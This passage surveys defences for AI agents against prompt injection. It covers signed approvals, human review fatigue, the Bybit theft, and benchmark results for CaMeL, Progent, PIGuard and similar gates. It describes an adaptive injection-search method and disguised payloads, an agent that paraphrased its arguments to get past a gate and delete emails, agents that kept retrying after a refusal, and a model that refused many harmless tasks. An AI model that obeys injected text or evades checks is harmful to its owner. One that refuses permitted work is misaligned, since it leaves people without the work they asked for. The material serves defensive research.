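The reliability of the certificates also depends on the parties that issue them. A signature shows that the testing service reported a pass, not that the software works, and an attacker who steals the service's key can certify anything. A fact can change between the check and the action, for instance if a regulator revokes a doctor's licence. Making certificates expire quickly shortens that period but cannot remove it. Salfeld-Nebgen has published working software to illustrate the design but reports no measurements of its security.

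An action can meet every certified precondition without anyone wanting it. A misled agent could request a release that passes every test on a day when the company has decided to release nothing. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub does not check whether the request matches its owner's real goal, and that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each follow the rules. For a high-risk action, a designer could require both kinds of attestation. In the health-check case, the monitoring company could certify that it controls the address, and the owner could approve the job.

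### What payment rules bind

European banks have used a similar approval for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires an authentication code for most remote electronic payments. The bank has to show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code works only for that amount and payee. The bank may accept each code only once, and the payer has to authenticate with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are.

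These rules closely match the parts of a grant. The link to the amount and payee serves the same purpose as the digest, and the rule that a code works only once serves that of the nonce. The regulation also requires banks to protect the information they display to the payer from tampering, since a code linked to the exact amount is of little use if the payer saw the wrong amount. It does not prescribe a technology, so a bank may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or another method that meets the requirements.

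The code covers only the payee and the amount, which is usually enough for a payment. Few other actions can be summarized so briefly. Any part of an email's text can be harmful, and a single option can make a shell command harmful, so a grant for either has to cover the full text. When a payer approves a batch of payments, the code has to match the total and the list of payees, but the rule does not require it to match how the total is divided among them.

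The regulation also permits exceptions, because a code for every payment would be a burden:

| Exception | What still needs a code | What a misled agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees | Creating or changing the payer's list | Pay the wrong amount to someone on the list |
| Recurring payments | Setting up, changing or first starting a series with the same amount and payee | Little, unless the owner approved a bad series |
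| Small online payments of up to €30 | The next payment after a limit on their total or number | Make several small payments to an attacker |

The health-check job resembles a recurring payment because the owner approves it once and it then runs every day. The payment rule is safe to the extent that the amount and payee stay the same each time. A scheduled job would need a similar guarantee that neither the address nor the kind of data it sends can change without another approval.

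Banks that use these exceptions must also record the value of fraudulent payments at least every three months, with separate figures for payments that used a code and for each exception. Designers of agents could likewise allow some actions without an attestation and track how often those actions are harmful.

These payment rules still apply, but the EU is replacing the directive they supplement. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029. One change will make banks fully refund customers who were tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank and who report the fraud promptly. A payment with a valid code can therefore still be the result of deception.

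An agent that shops for its owner needs a more flexible approval, because the owner may not know the seller or the final price in advance. One option is a mandate, signed by the owner, that states what the agent may buy and within what limits. Similarly, under the payment regulation, the payer consents to a maximum when the final amount is unknown, and the code is specific to that maximum.

The more exact a mandate is, the better it protects the owner. If it names the goods, the seller, the price and the delivery address, and works only once, it is an action attestation. If it permits any pair of running shoes for up to €120, it is closer to Dongol's Tool Approval. An attacker could then use a malicious web page to trick the agent into paying them €120 for worthless shoes, and the purchase would satisfy the mandate and use it up. The owner could sign the broad mandate for the search and approve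 the exact purchase before the agent pays, but then the agent could not complete the purchase while the owner was away.

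## What an approver can and cannot check

A valid grant proves that a trusted party approved one exact action. It does not prove that the action was wise, or even that the approver knew what it would do. Approval protects an owner only if four conditions hold:

- The display matches what the runtime will execute.
- The approver understands the display well enough to recognise a harmful action.
- Requests are few enough for the approver to read each one.
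- No attacker controls the device that displays the request and signs the answer.

The digest, nonce and signature in a grant don't establish any of these.

### What you see is what you sign

In research on digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign" means that the display matches the signed data. This is hard to guarantee because the signature covers bytes, and the signer reads text that a program produced from them. The signature doesn't record what was on the screen.

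An attacker who alters the program can make it display one thing and sign another. Even an unaltered program may show the data in a form the signer can't read, such as a long string of code. Engineers call approving such data "blind signing."

Maloyan and Namiot's gate has the same gap. Suppose the owner's phone displays a health check that reports to the owner but signs a job that reports to a stranger. The owner has issued a valid grant for the second job, so the gate allows it without violating the soundness theorem. Maloyan and Namiot also consider a harmful action whose full text looks harmless on the phone. They expect showing the full text to prevent most such mistakes, but they also expect people to misread some long texts, and they have not yet measured how often.

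### The Bybit theft

A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows how much can depend on what approvers see on the display. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates it to about 21 February 2025. The theft didn't involve AI agents, but Bybit's approval process was stricter than the ones most agents have. Bybit kept the money in an offline wallet, and each transfer needed at least three authorised signers.

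The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes Sygnia, the company that investigated the theft, as saying that "a threat actor intervened and manipulated the transaction" during a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. The signers were using a web interface from an outside supplier, Safe. Sygnia traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that Sygnia had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. The MSMT, a group of governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, reports that North Korea also went through suppliers in other large thefts from exchanges.

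Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, infer that the web page showed the signers the transfer they intended. But the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers didn't have to forge a signature, and requiring three signers didn't help because all three relied on the same interface.

The signers also had hardware devices that could display the transaction, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without checking the full details there. Even if they had checked, they might not have noticed the change. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and altered transactions could have looked and found the data so hard to read that a signer could easily mistake one for the other. One important setting differed, but Bybit had used the same setting for a legitimate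 transaction in January.

Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet, limited to the kinds of transfer Bybit needed, could have shown each transfer in readable form. A closed action set can help an agent's owner in the same way, because a request with a few typed arguments is much easier to display than a program.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve almost all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they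 see a danger.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for instance because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

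*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, reports that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended limit. A refusal, like an approval, may cover only one exact action. A misled agent could therefore keep proposing variations until its owner gives in, unless the runtime limits the number of attempts.

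### How well people notice a bad request

Researchers plant harmful requests to measure how often people miss them, because usage figures can't show this. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so an attacker who controls the model could make approval more likely by sending dozens of harmless requests before a harmful one. Anthropic published the study in support of its own automated reviewer. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own projects.

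*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, so an approver can't detect the problem from the request alone.

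In a third study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

| Study and type of request | Approvers | Bad requests per approver | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, a command in a coding session | 1,053 | 1 in a whole session | 86.4% |
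| Hossain and colleagues, a short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, a plain-language description of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but participants in the two smaller studies saw bad requests far more often than most owners would. Someone who sees one bad request in several hundred has less reason to look for it. Yan's figure also includes actions that people may have wanted, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved.

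*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a compromised agent while they work with it. Of 303 participants in realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, only 8.6% perceived the deception. In some scenarios, experts were more susceptible than other participants. Security warnings often increased users' trust in the agent, but the effective ones interrupted the task and were quick to verify.

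### A day's attention

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the volume of requests limits careful review. Suppose an owner will spend T seconds a day on approvals, a careful reading takes s seconds, and the agent makes n requests. The owner reads requests at random until the time runs out and approves the rest unread. Let q be the share of harmful actions that trigger a request at all, and a the chance that a careful reading catches one. Then

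share of harmful actions caught = q × a × min(1, T / (n × s))

With T = 600 seconds, s = 30 seconds and a = 80%, the results are as follows:

| When the agent asks | Requests per day (n) | Harmful actions that trigger a request (q) | Requests read carefully | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before every consequential action | 100 | 100% | 20% | 16% |
| The same, with labels that spread too widely | 400 | 100% | 5% | 4% |
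| Only before high-risk actions | 15 | 80% | 100% | 64% |

Reading all 100 requests at the assumed 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes. That time is realistic for a detailed request, since the median decision took 33.2 seconds with the most developed display that Hossain and colleagues tested. In Yan's study, participants who judged every action spent only about eight seconds on each.

### Asking only about high-risk actions

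In the example, asking the owner about fewer actions quadruples the number of harmful ones caught. This works only if the filter flags most harmful actions and the owner uses the saved time to read the remaining requests carefully.

Anthropic's filter is a model that reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so text injected into a web page can't reach it directly. The filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study. Requiring both the filter and the tester to approve would have stopped only six more.

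The filter did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised, missing 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic advises against using the filter in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. Like any model that screens another, the filter is not a full out-of-loop control.

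Yan tested a different filter, in which a model sorted tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a rule forbidding each category, the filter let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools that the system blocked or asked about from 4% to 7%.

Yan's user study also gives reason to doubt that owners would spend the saved time reading carefully. In one group, a model cut the requests from 18 to 10 while keeping all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged every request. A third group wrote rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received 10.9 requests on average and approved 66.8% of those that went beyond the task. The study can't fully explain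 this difference, partly because Yan assigned later recruits only to the third group. The session was also too short to show whether fewer requests would prevent fatigue over weeks.

### Showing the action in plain terms

Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people increasingly helpful displays:

| Display | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
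| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instruction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display, for example, told the approver that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organising it is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either of the two fullest displays.

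Better displays also make it more important to limit the number of requests, because they take longer to read. The most developed one took twice as long as the short description, so an owner could review only half as many requests in the same ten minutes.

A plain statement of the consequence also has to be true. Hossain and colleagues generate it from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's account. In a separate test with 120 violations, their monitor flagged 107, missed seven and reported having too little evidence to judge six. They have not tested whether people notice when the statement is wrong. A confident but false statement could mislead an owner who would otherwise have checked the details.

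### A separate trusted device

A second device can protect the approver when an attacker controls the first one. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers run a verification program on a separate secure computer, then compare its digest of the transaction with the one on their hardware wallet, byte by byte. A mismatch would show that the wallet was about to sign a different transaction.

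Matching digests show only that both devices have the same transaction. If both received it from the same compromised source, the digests would match even though the transaction was wrong. The signer also can't tell from a digest what the transaction will do. For an agent, the second device should therefore receive the full action from the runtime and produce its own readable display. If the model wrote the description, a misled model could control what the owner sees.

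Comparing digests is practical for a rare, large transfer but not for 100 requests a day. An attacker can also target the separate device, although a phone or hardware wallet that does little else has fewer ways in than a computer full of other software.

### Machine-checked preconditions and the unfamiliar address

Software can check some facts better than a human approver because it doesn't get tired or rely on what a screen shows. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking transactions against preset policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. With institutional attestation, software can also check facts that only outside parties can certify.

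These checks can't establish that the owner wants the action, so Salfeld-Nebgen suggests that a person review new or unusual patterns. Collecting several certificates for each action also takes too much time for frequent, routine work.

Suppose every remedy works in the health-check case. The owner's phone is secure, and the owner gets only one approval request that day. The request correctly shows that the agent will send a daily report to an address that came from a stranger's email. The owner reads the whole request, wants the health check and doesn't recognise the address.

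The source of the address adds little, because the owner mentioned the email when asking for the job. A certificate could confirm who controls the address, but the stranger does control it and could obtain one honestly. A certificate would help only if it named an organisation that the owner already knew and trusted.

The owner could contact the supposed monitoring company using details from an old invoice instead of the email. The approval screen could also make refusal easy by offering a health check that reports only to the owner, since a computer can be monitored without involving a stranger. If the unfamiliar detail were a landlord's new account number, there would be no such alternative, and the owner would have to verify it with the landlord or leave the rent unpaid.

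## Measured security and lost usefulness

A low rate of successful attacks is not enough to show that a defence works well, because a gate that refused everything would also achieve it. Many studies of agent defences therefore use a benchmark called AgentDojo to measure both security and how much work the agent completes.

### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo simulates four settings: a bank account, a team on the messaging service Slack, a travel service, and an office with email, a calendar and files. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 949 test cases. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the file also contains text meant to make the agent send money to the attacker. For each test case, ordinary code checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

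Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, describe the benchmark's three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share it completes when the attacker's text is present.
- Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Any one of these measures can mislead. When Xu and colleagues tested DRIFT on 15 open models, no attack succeeded on four of them, mainly because the agent did so little, completing fewer than 10% of its tasks. Utility can also rise under attack. When Chen and colleagues rewarded their automated attacker for letting the user's task succeed as well, GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of tasks, compared with 80.4% without an attack. A user whose task was done properly has less reason to check what else the agent did.

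An attack success rate of zero also depends on which attack goals are counted. One of AgentDojo's travel goals is only to make the agent include a certain sentence in its answer. A control on actions can't stop that, so Xu and colleagues left the 20 cases with this goal out of their attack success rate.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates security

AgentDojo comes with a few attack texts written by hand. The usual one is worded as an important message from the user to the AI assistant, with an instruction to do another task first. A filter that has learned to recognise this style will score well even if it can't recognise other attacks.

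The best of six fixed injection texts succeeded in 23.6% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, while texts that Chen and colleagues produced by reinforcement learning succeeded in 58.0%. For GPT-5-nano, the figures were 1.6% and 11.5%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, the fixed texts never succeeded, but the learned ones did in 21.9% of cases. These higher rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed, because the automated attacker had up to 260 attempts at each case and knew what the user had asked for, which a stranger sending an email usually wouldn't know.

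Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker much less. It doesn't know the user's request or which defence is in place, and it learns only how many times each text succeeded. It has to find one text that works across different requests, because a real attacker plants a single email or review for whoever reads it. The search has four steps:

1. The software tries some known attacks and ranks them by their number of successes.
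2. A language model reads the ranking and suggests why some texts failed.
3. The model writes a new text, and the software tries it and adds it to the ranking.
4. After six rounds, the software keeps the best new text.

The tests covered ten defences on five models. Two of the defences add reminders or markers to the prompt, four filter what the agent reads, and four restrict what it may do. The last group includes Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL, and also ROPE, which blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content instead of the user. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office setting, where agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, which left 389 cases. The results for GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily misled model, show the differences most clearly:

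| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes suspected instructions | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions to a plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
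| Progent | Restricts actions by a policy | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Restricts where arguments come from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Restricts where arguments come from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard would look as secure as CaMeL if the fixed attack were the only test. Some adaptive rates are lower than the fixed ones because the search had to return a new text, whereas a real attacker could use whichever text worked better.

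Newer models are much harder to mislead. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded in only 1.8% of cases with no defence at all, so tests on that model are of little use for distinguishing good defences from bad ones. Ma and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model, but only with PIGuard. With that filter on, no fixed attack succeeded but 8.2% of adaptive ones still did, and the agent completed 54.4% of its tasks, down from 89.5% without the filter.

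### Why limits on arguments did best

In the bill case, PIGuard removed nearly all of the fixed attack, so the agent had nothing left to act on. The adaptive version contained no instruction the filter could recognise. It looked like part of the bill, with a small fee and a notice that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill was settled.

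A developer could retrain the filter on such texts, but the attacker could then repeat the search against the new filter. Rewording has no such effect on CaMeL or ROPE, because the account number still came from the file, not from the user, however natural the notice sounds. Ma and colleagues give this as the reason these two designs were the most robust.

The protection depends on a policy that covers the right arguments. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE stopped every attack in the bank setting but let through 11.4% of the adaptive attacks on Slack. The attacker was also fairly weak. Doubling the number of rounds raised the success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%, and Nasr and colleagues did not test their much stronger attackers against a defence that restricts actions. The case for CaMeL and ROPE therefore rests more on the reasoning about origins than on the low figures in the table.

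Attacks also succeed more often when the user leaves more to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups, with these results for the adaptive attack on GPT-4o-mini:

| What the user specifies | Example | No defence | PIGuard | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | Change my address to this one | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| The action but not all its details | Pay the bill in this file | 60.5% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
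| Neither | Do everything on my to-do list | 79.2% | 54.2% | 8.3% |

The last group has only 24 cases, so its figures are rough. Progent's rate there is low because its policy often limits the agent to read-only tools when the request names no action. The attacker then can't make the agent pay anyone, but the agent can't complete the owner's to-do list either.

A second benchmark, AgentDyn, has more open-ended tasks and revealed this loss of usefulness. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks with no defense, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs detailed policies for each setting. They cite AgentDyn's developers, who found that with CaMeL every model scored zero on all three measures, meaning that no attack succeeded and the models completed no tasks.

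### CaMeL's record since 2025

CaMeL's developers first tested it on AgentDojo in 2025, with a single agent. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL was much more secure in that evaluation than tool filtering, spotlighting or the sandwich defence, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. In later tests, CaMeL has remained secure, but the drop has often been larger.

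The comparison by Xu and colleagues on small models, published in November 2026, is one of them. Each defence faced the same fixed attack on the same 15 models:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
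| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL uses so many tokens because each attempt to repair a program that doesn't run requires another call to the model. CapLite avoids this by having the model fill in a list of calls instead of writing a program.

CapLite still loses more than half of the tasks that the undefended agent completes. In 43% of its failures without an attack, the model's plan left out a change that the task required, and the agent can't add one after it starts reading. In another 38%, the agent carried out its whole plan and still got the task wrong. Only 8% to 12% of failures came from CapLite asking the user to confirm a value, which the test counted as a failure because nobody was there to answer. Some of those tasks would succeed if the user answered.

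When Xu and colleagues removed CapLite's final check, eight of the models completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The zero in the table came mostly from a fixed attack. That result is better evidence for CapLite, whose check is ordinary code, than for a filter, for which it would be weak evidence. Xu and colleagues also audited 25,452 logged runs and found no call that broke CapLite's rules. Those rules don't cover the wording of a message or the agent's final answer, so an attacker can still influence both.

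### CaMeL with several agents

In many products, one agent now gives tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found in October 2026 that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group. In their example, a user asks for a summary of some job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicants' details from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never lets that text affect its plan, but it pastes the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planner reads the attacker's text and adds the email to its plan.

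In this error, as with the compaction summary that appeared in the user's place, text loses its untrusted label when it moves from one part of the system to another. The fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the next planner reads and a set of variables whose contents are hidden from it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and tested five models. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL applied separately to each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to another. The tests ran without CaMeL's policies on where data may go, so they show only that attackers couldn't add steps to a plan.

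Both versions needed detailed tool descriptions. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the result. CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles a result before any result exists, so it must know in advance whether a tool will return, for example, a list of names or a table with dates. The usual descriptions in these benchmarks omit this information, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it for every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done in 2025. This has to be done only once per tool, but a CaMeL agent connected to a badly documented service is likely to fail often.

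On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered halfway through that it needed a step its program didn't contain. In other failures, one agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, and the coordinating agent's program continued using that data.

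### Refusing too much

Some controls stop every attack in a test by refusing a whole class of requests. In a test of policy routing, Leong labelled each source in advance and blocked privileged requests from certain sources before calling the model. Attacks succeeded in 18.5% of 750 trials on three models without a defence, and in none of another 750 with every part of the defence on. But that setting blocked every harmless privileged request from a user or a tool. An owner who asked the agent to delete a folder would have got the same refusal as an attacker. Since the system never called the model in these cases, the result shows that the software applied its labels, but not whether it could tell good requests from bad ones.

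Finer checks cause fewer refusals, but they can still block harmless actions and allow harmful ones. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that records fragments of what an agent reads and looks for them in what it later sends or writes. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, the gate refused at least one action, for a total of eight refusals. Five occurred because the agent was legitimately reusing text from a file, two were mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. An agent can sometimes find another way to complete a task after a refusal, and the study didn't record how many of the six tasks failed.

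That ability also let the agent get past the gate. In one scenario, a planted note falsely claims that the user has given standing approval to delete emails permanently. AGATE refused a call because of matching text, but the agent then rewrote the arguments and called the deletion tool successfully. The mailbox was simulated, but any gate that compares fragments is vulnerable to this kind of paraphrasing. Maloyan and Namiot's gate would use its labels to refuse the rewritten call, but it would also refuse more legitimate reuse, which already accounts for most of AGATE's refusals.

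### Checks that help the agent succeed

Outside checks can also help an agent get more work right. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* with an airline's customer-service agent. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations, but the cancellation tool accepts any correctly formatted request. When the model overlooks the policy, the tool cancels the booking and reports success, and neither the agent nor anyone reading the log sees an error. In the tests, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures were silent in this way.

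Reddy and colleagues added four short checks that read the database before each change and block the change if it breaks a rule. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%. The improvement came mostly from tasks in which a check blocked a change.

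The cancellation check made nearly all the correct refusals in an audit. It refused 161 actions, all correctly. A deterministic rule makes the same decision every time, even when that decision is wrong. The check on baggage charges made 42 refusals, of which two were correct, and removing it improved the agent's results.

The gain depends on the tools, and extra checks made no clear difference in a shop whose tools already enforced the policy. Each refusal also came with a reason, which may have helped the agent find a permitted alternative, so blocking may account for only part of the gain. Reddy and colleagues designed the checks for reliability, not security. If a check crashes, the action goes ahead, whereas a fail-closed design would block it.

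### Three positions

These results bear on a disagreement about where developers should put their effort.

Some people would improve the model's judgement first, because fixed rules miss some harms, such as a permitted deletion that the owner doesn't want. Yang's point that a repair and a theft can use the same command supports this view. They see the lasting solution as a model that understands what its owner wants and recognises when a stranger is interfering. Such a model could complete the to-do list without the attacker's item, whereas Progent would have to refuse the whole list.

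Others would rely only on checks outside the model for any limit that has to hold. Xu and colleagues argue that enforcement meant to work with any model can't depend on what the model writes. Leong reaches a similar conclusion about which records may enter the context and which files an agent may touch, and Bhattarai and Vu call for deterministic boundaries in their title. They accept that permitted actions will cause some harm, which a designer can reduce only by permitting less.

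The third position is to combine both approaches. Anthropic trains its models to resist injection but holds that protection in the model isn't enough on its own. Reddy and colleagues add that a better model makes violations less frequent, while a gate blocks every violation its rules cover, so a developer benefits from each.

The positions lead to different predictions:

| Question | Model first | Outside checks only | Both |
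|---|---|---|---|
| Will attacks on an unguarded model become too rare to matter? | Yes | No | They will become rarer but will still matter |
| Will outside checks keep costing useful work? | Yes, because rules can't judge meaning | Less, as permissions and planning improve | Less, especially with a capable model |
| Does a better model make the agent safer once the checks are in place? | Yes, it does most of the work | Not for anything the checks guarantee | Yes, for what the checks permit |

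The trend in unguarded models supports the case for improving the model itself. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general resistance. They cite a large public competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model they tried. Xu and colleagues' results for the Qwen3 family also showed that more capable models aren't always more resistant. A model can also break rules without an injection. In 43 of 250 trials of the airline test, GPT-5.2 proposed at least one change that the checks refused.

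The effect of outside checks varies too much to support a general prediction that they ruin an agent's usefulness. In AutoDojo's tests on GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced task completion by 40 percentage points and ROPE reduced it by 7. The airline checks increased task completion. Some evidence suggests that better models lose less, but the trend isn't steady. Without defenses, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed the most tasks of AutoDojo's five main models, but it also lost the most with CaMeL, falling from 89.5% to 38.6%.

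A model's own caution can also make it less useful by leading it to refuse harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 such tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. That figure can't describe the model's runs without CaMeL, since it completed 69.1% of the tasks in those runs.

The value of a better model behind an outside check is the hardest to measure. AutoDojo offers a partial test, because it used the same tasks and the same search for attacks on different models:

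| | No outside check | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Changing the model reduced successful attacks more than adding Progent did, and combining the two gave the lowest rate. This fits the layered position and gives some support to the first position. But the bottom row represents only about seven successful attacks without Progent and two with it, too few to show that Progent still helped after the model was changed. Progent also relies on a policy that a model writes, so the table can't show what a better model adds to a check that contains no model.

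Supporters of the second position concede that permitted actions can still cause harm. A direct test of whether a better model reduces that harm would keep the outside checks fixed, change only the model, and count only harm from permitted actions. Leong's trials with a token for one folder come closest, but 42 trials divided among three models are too few to show whether a better model would have left the permitted files alone.
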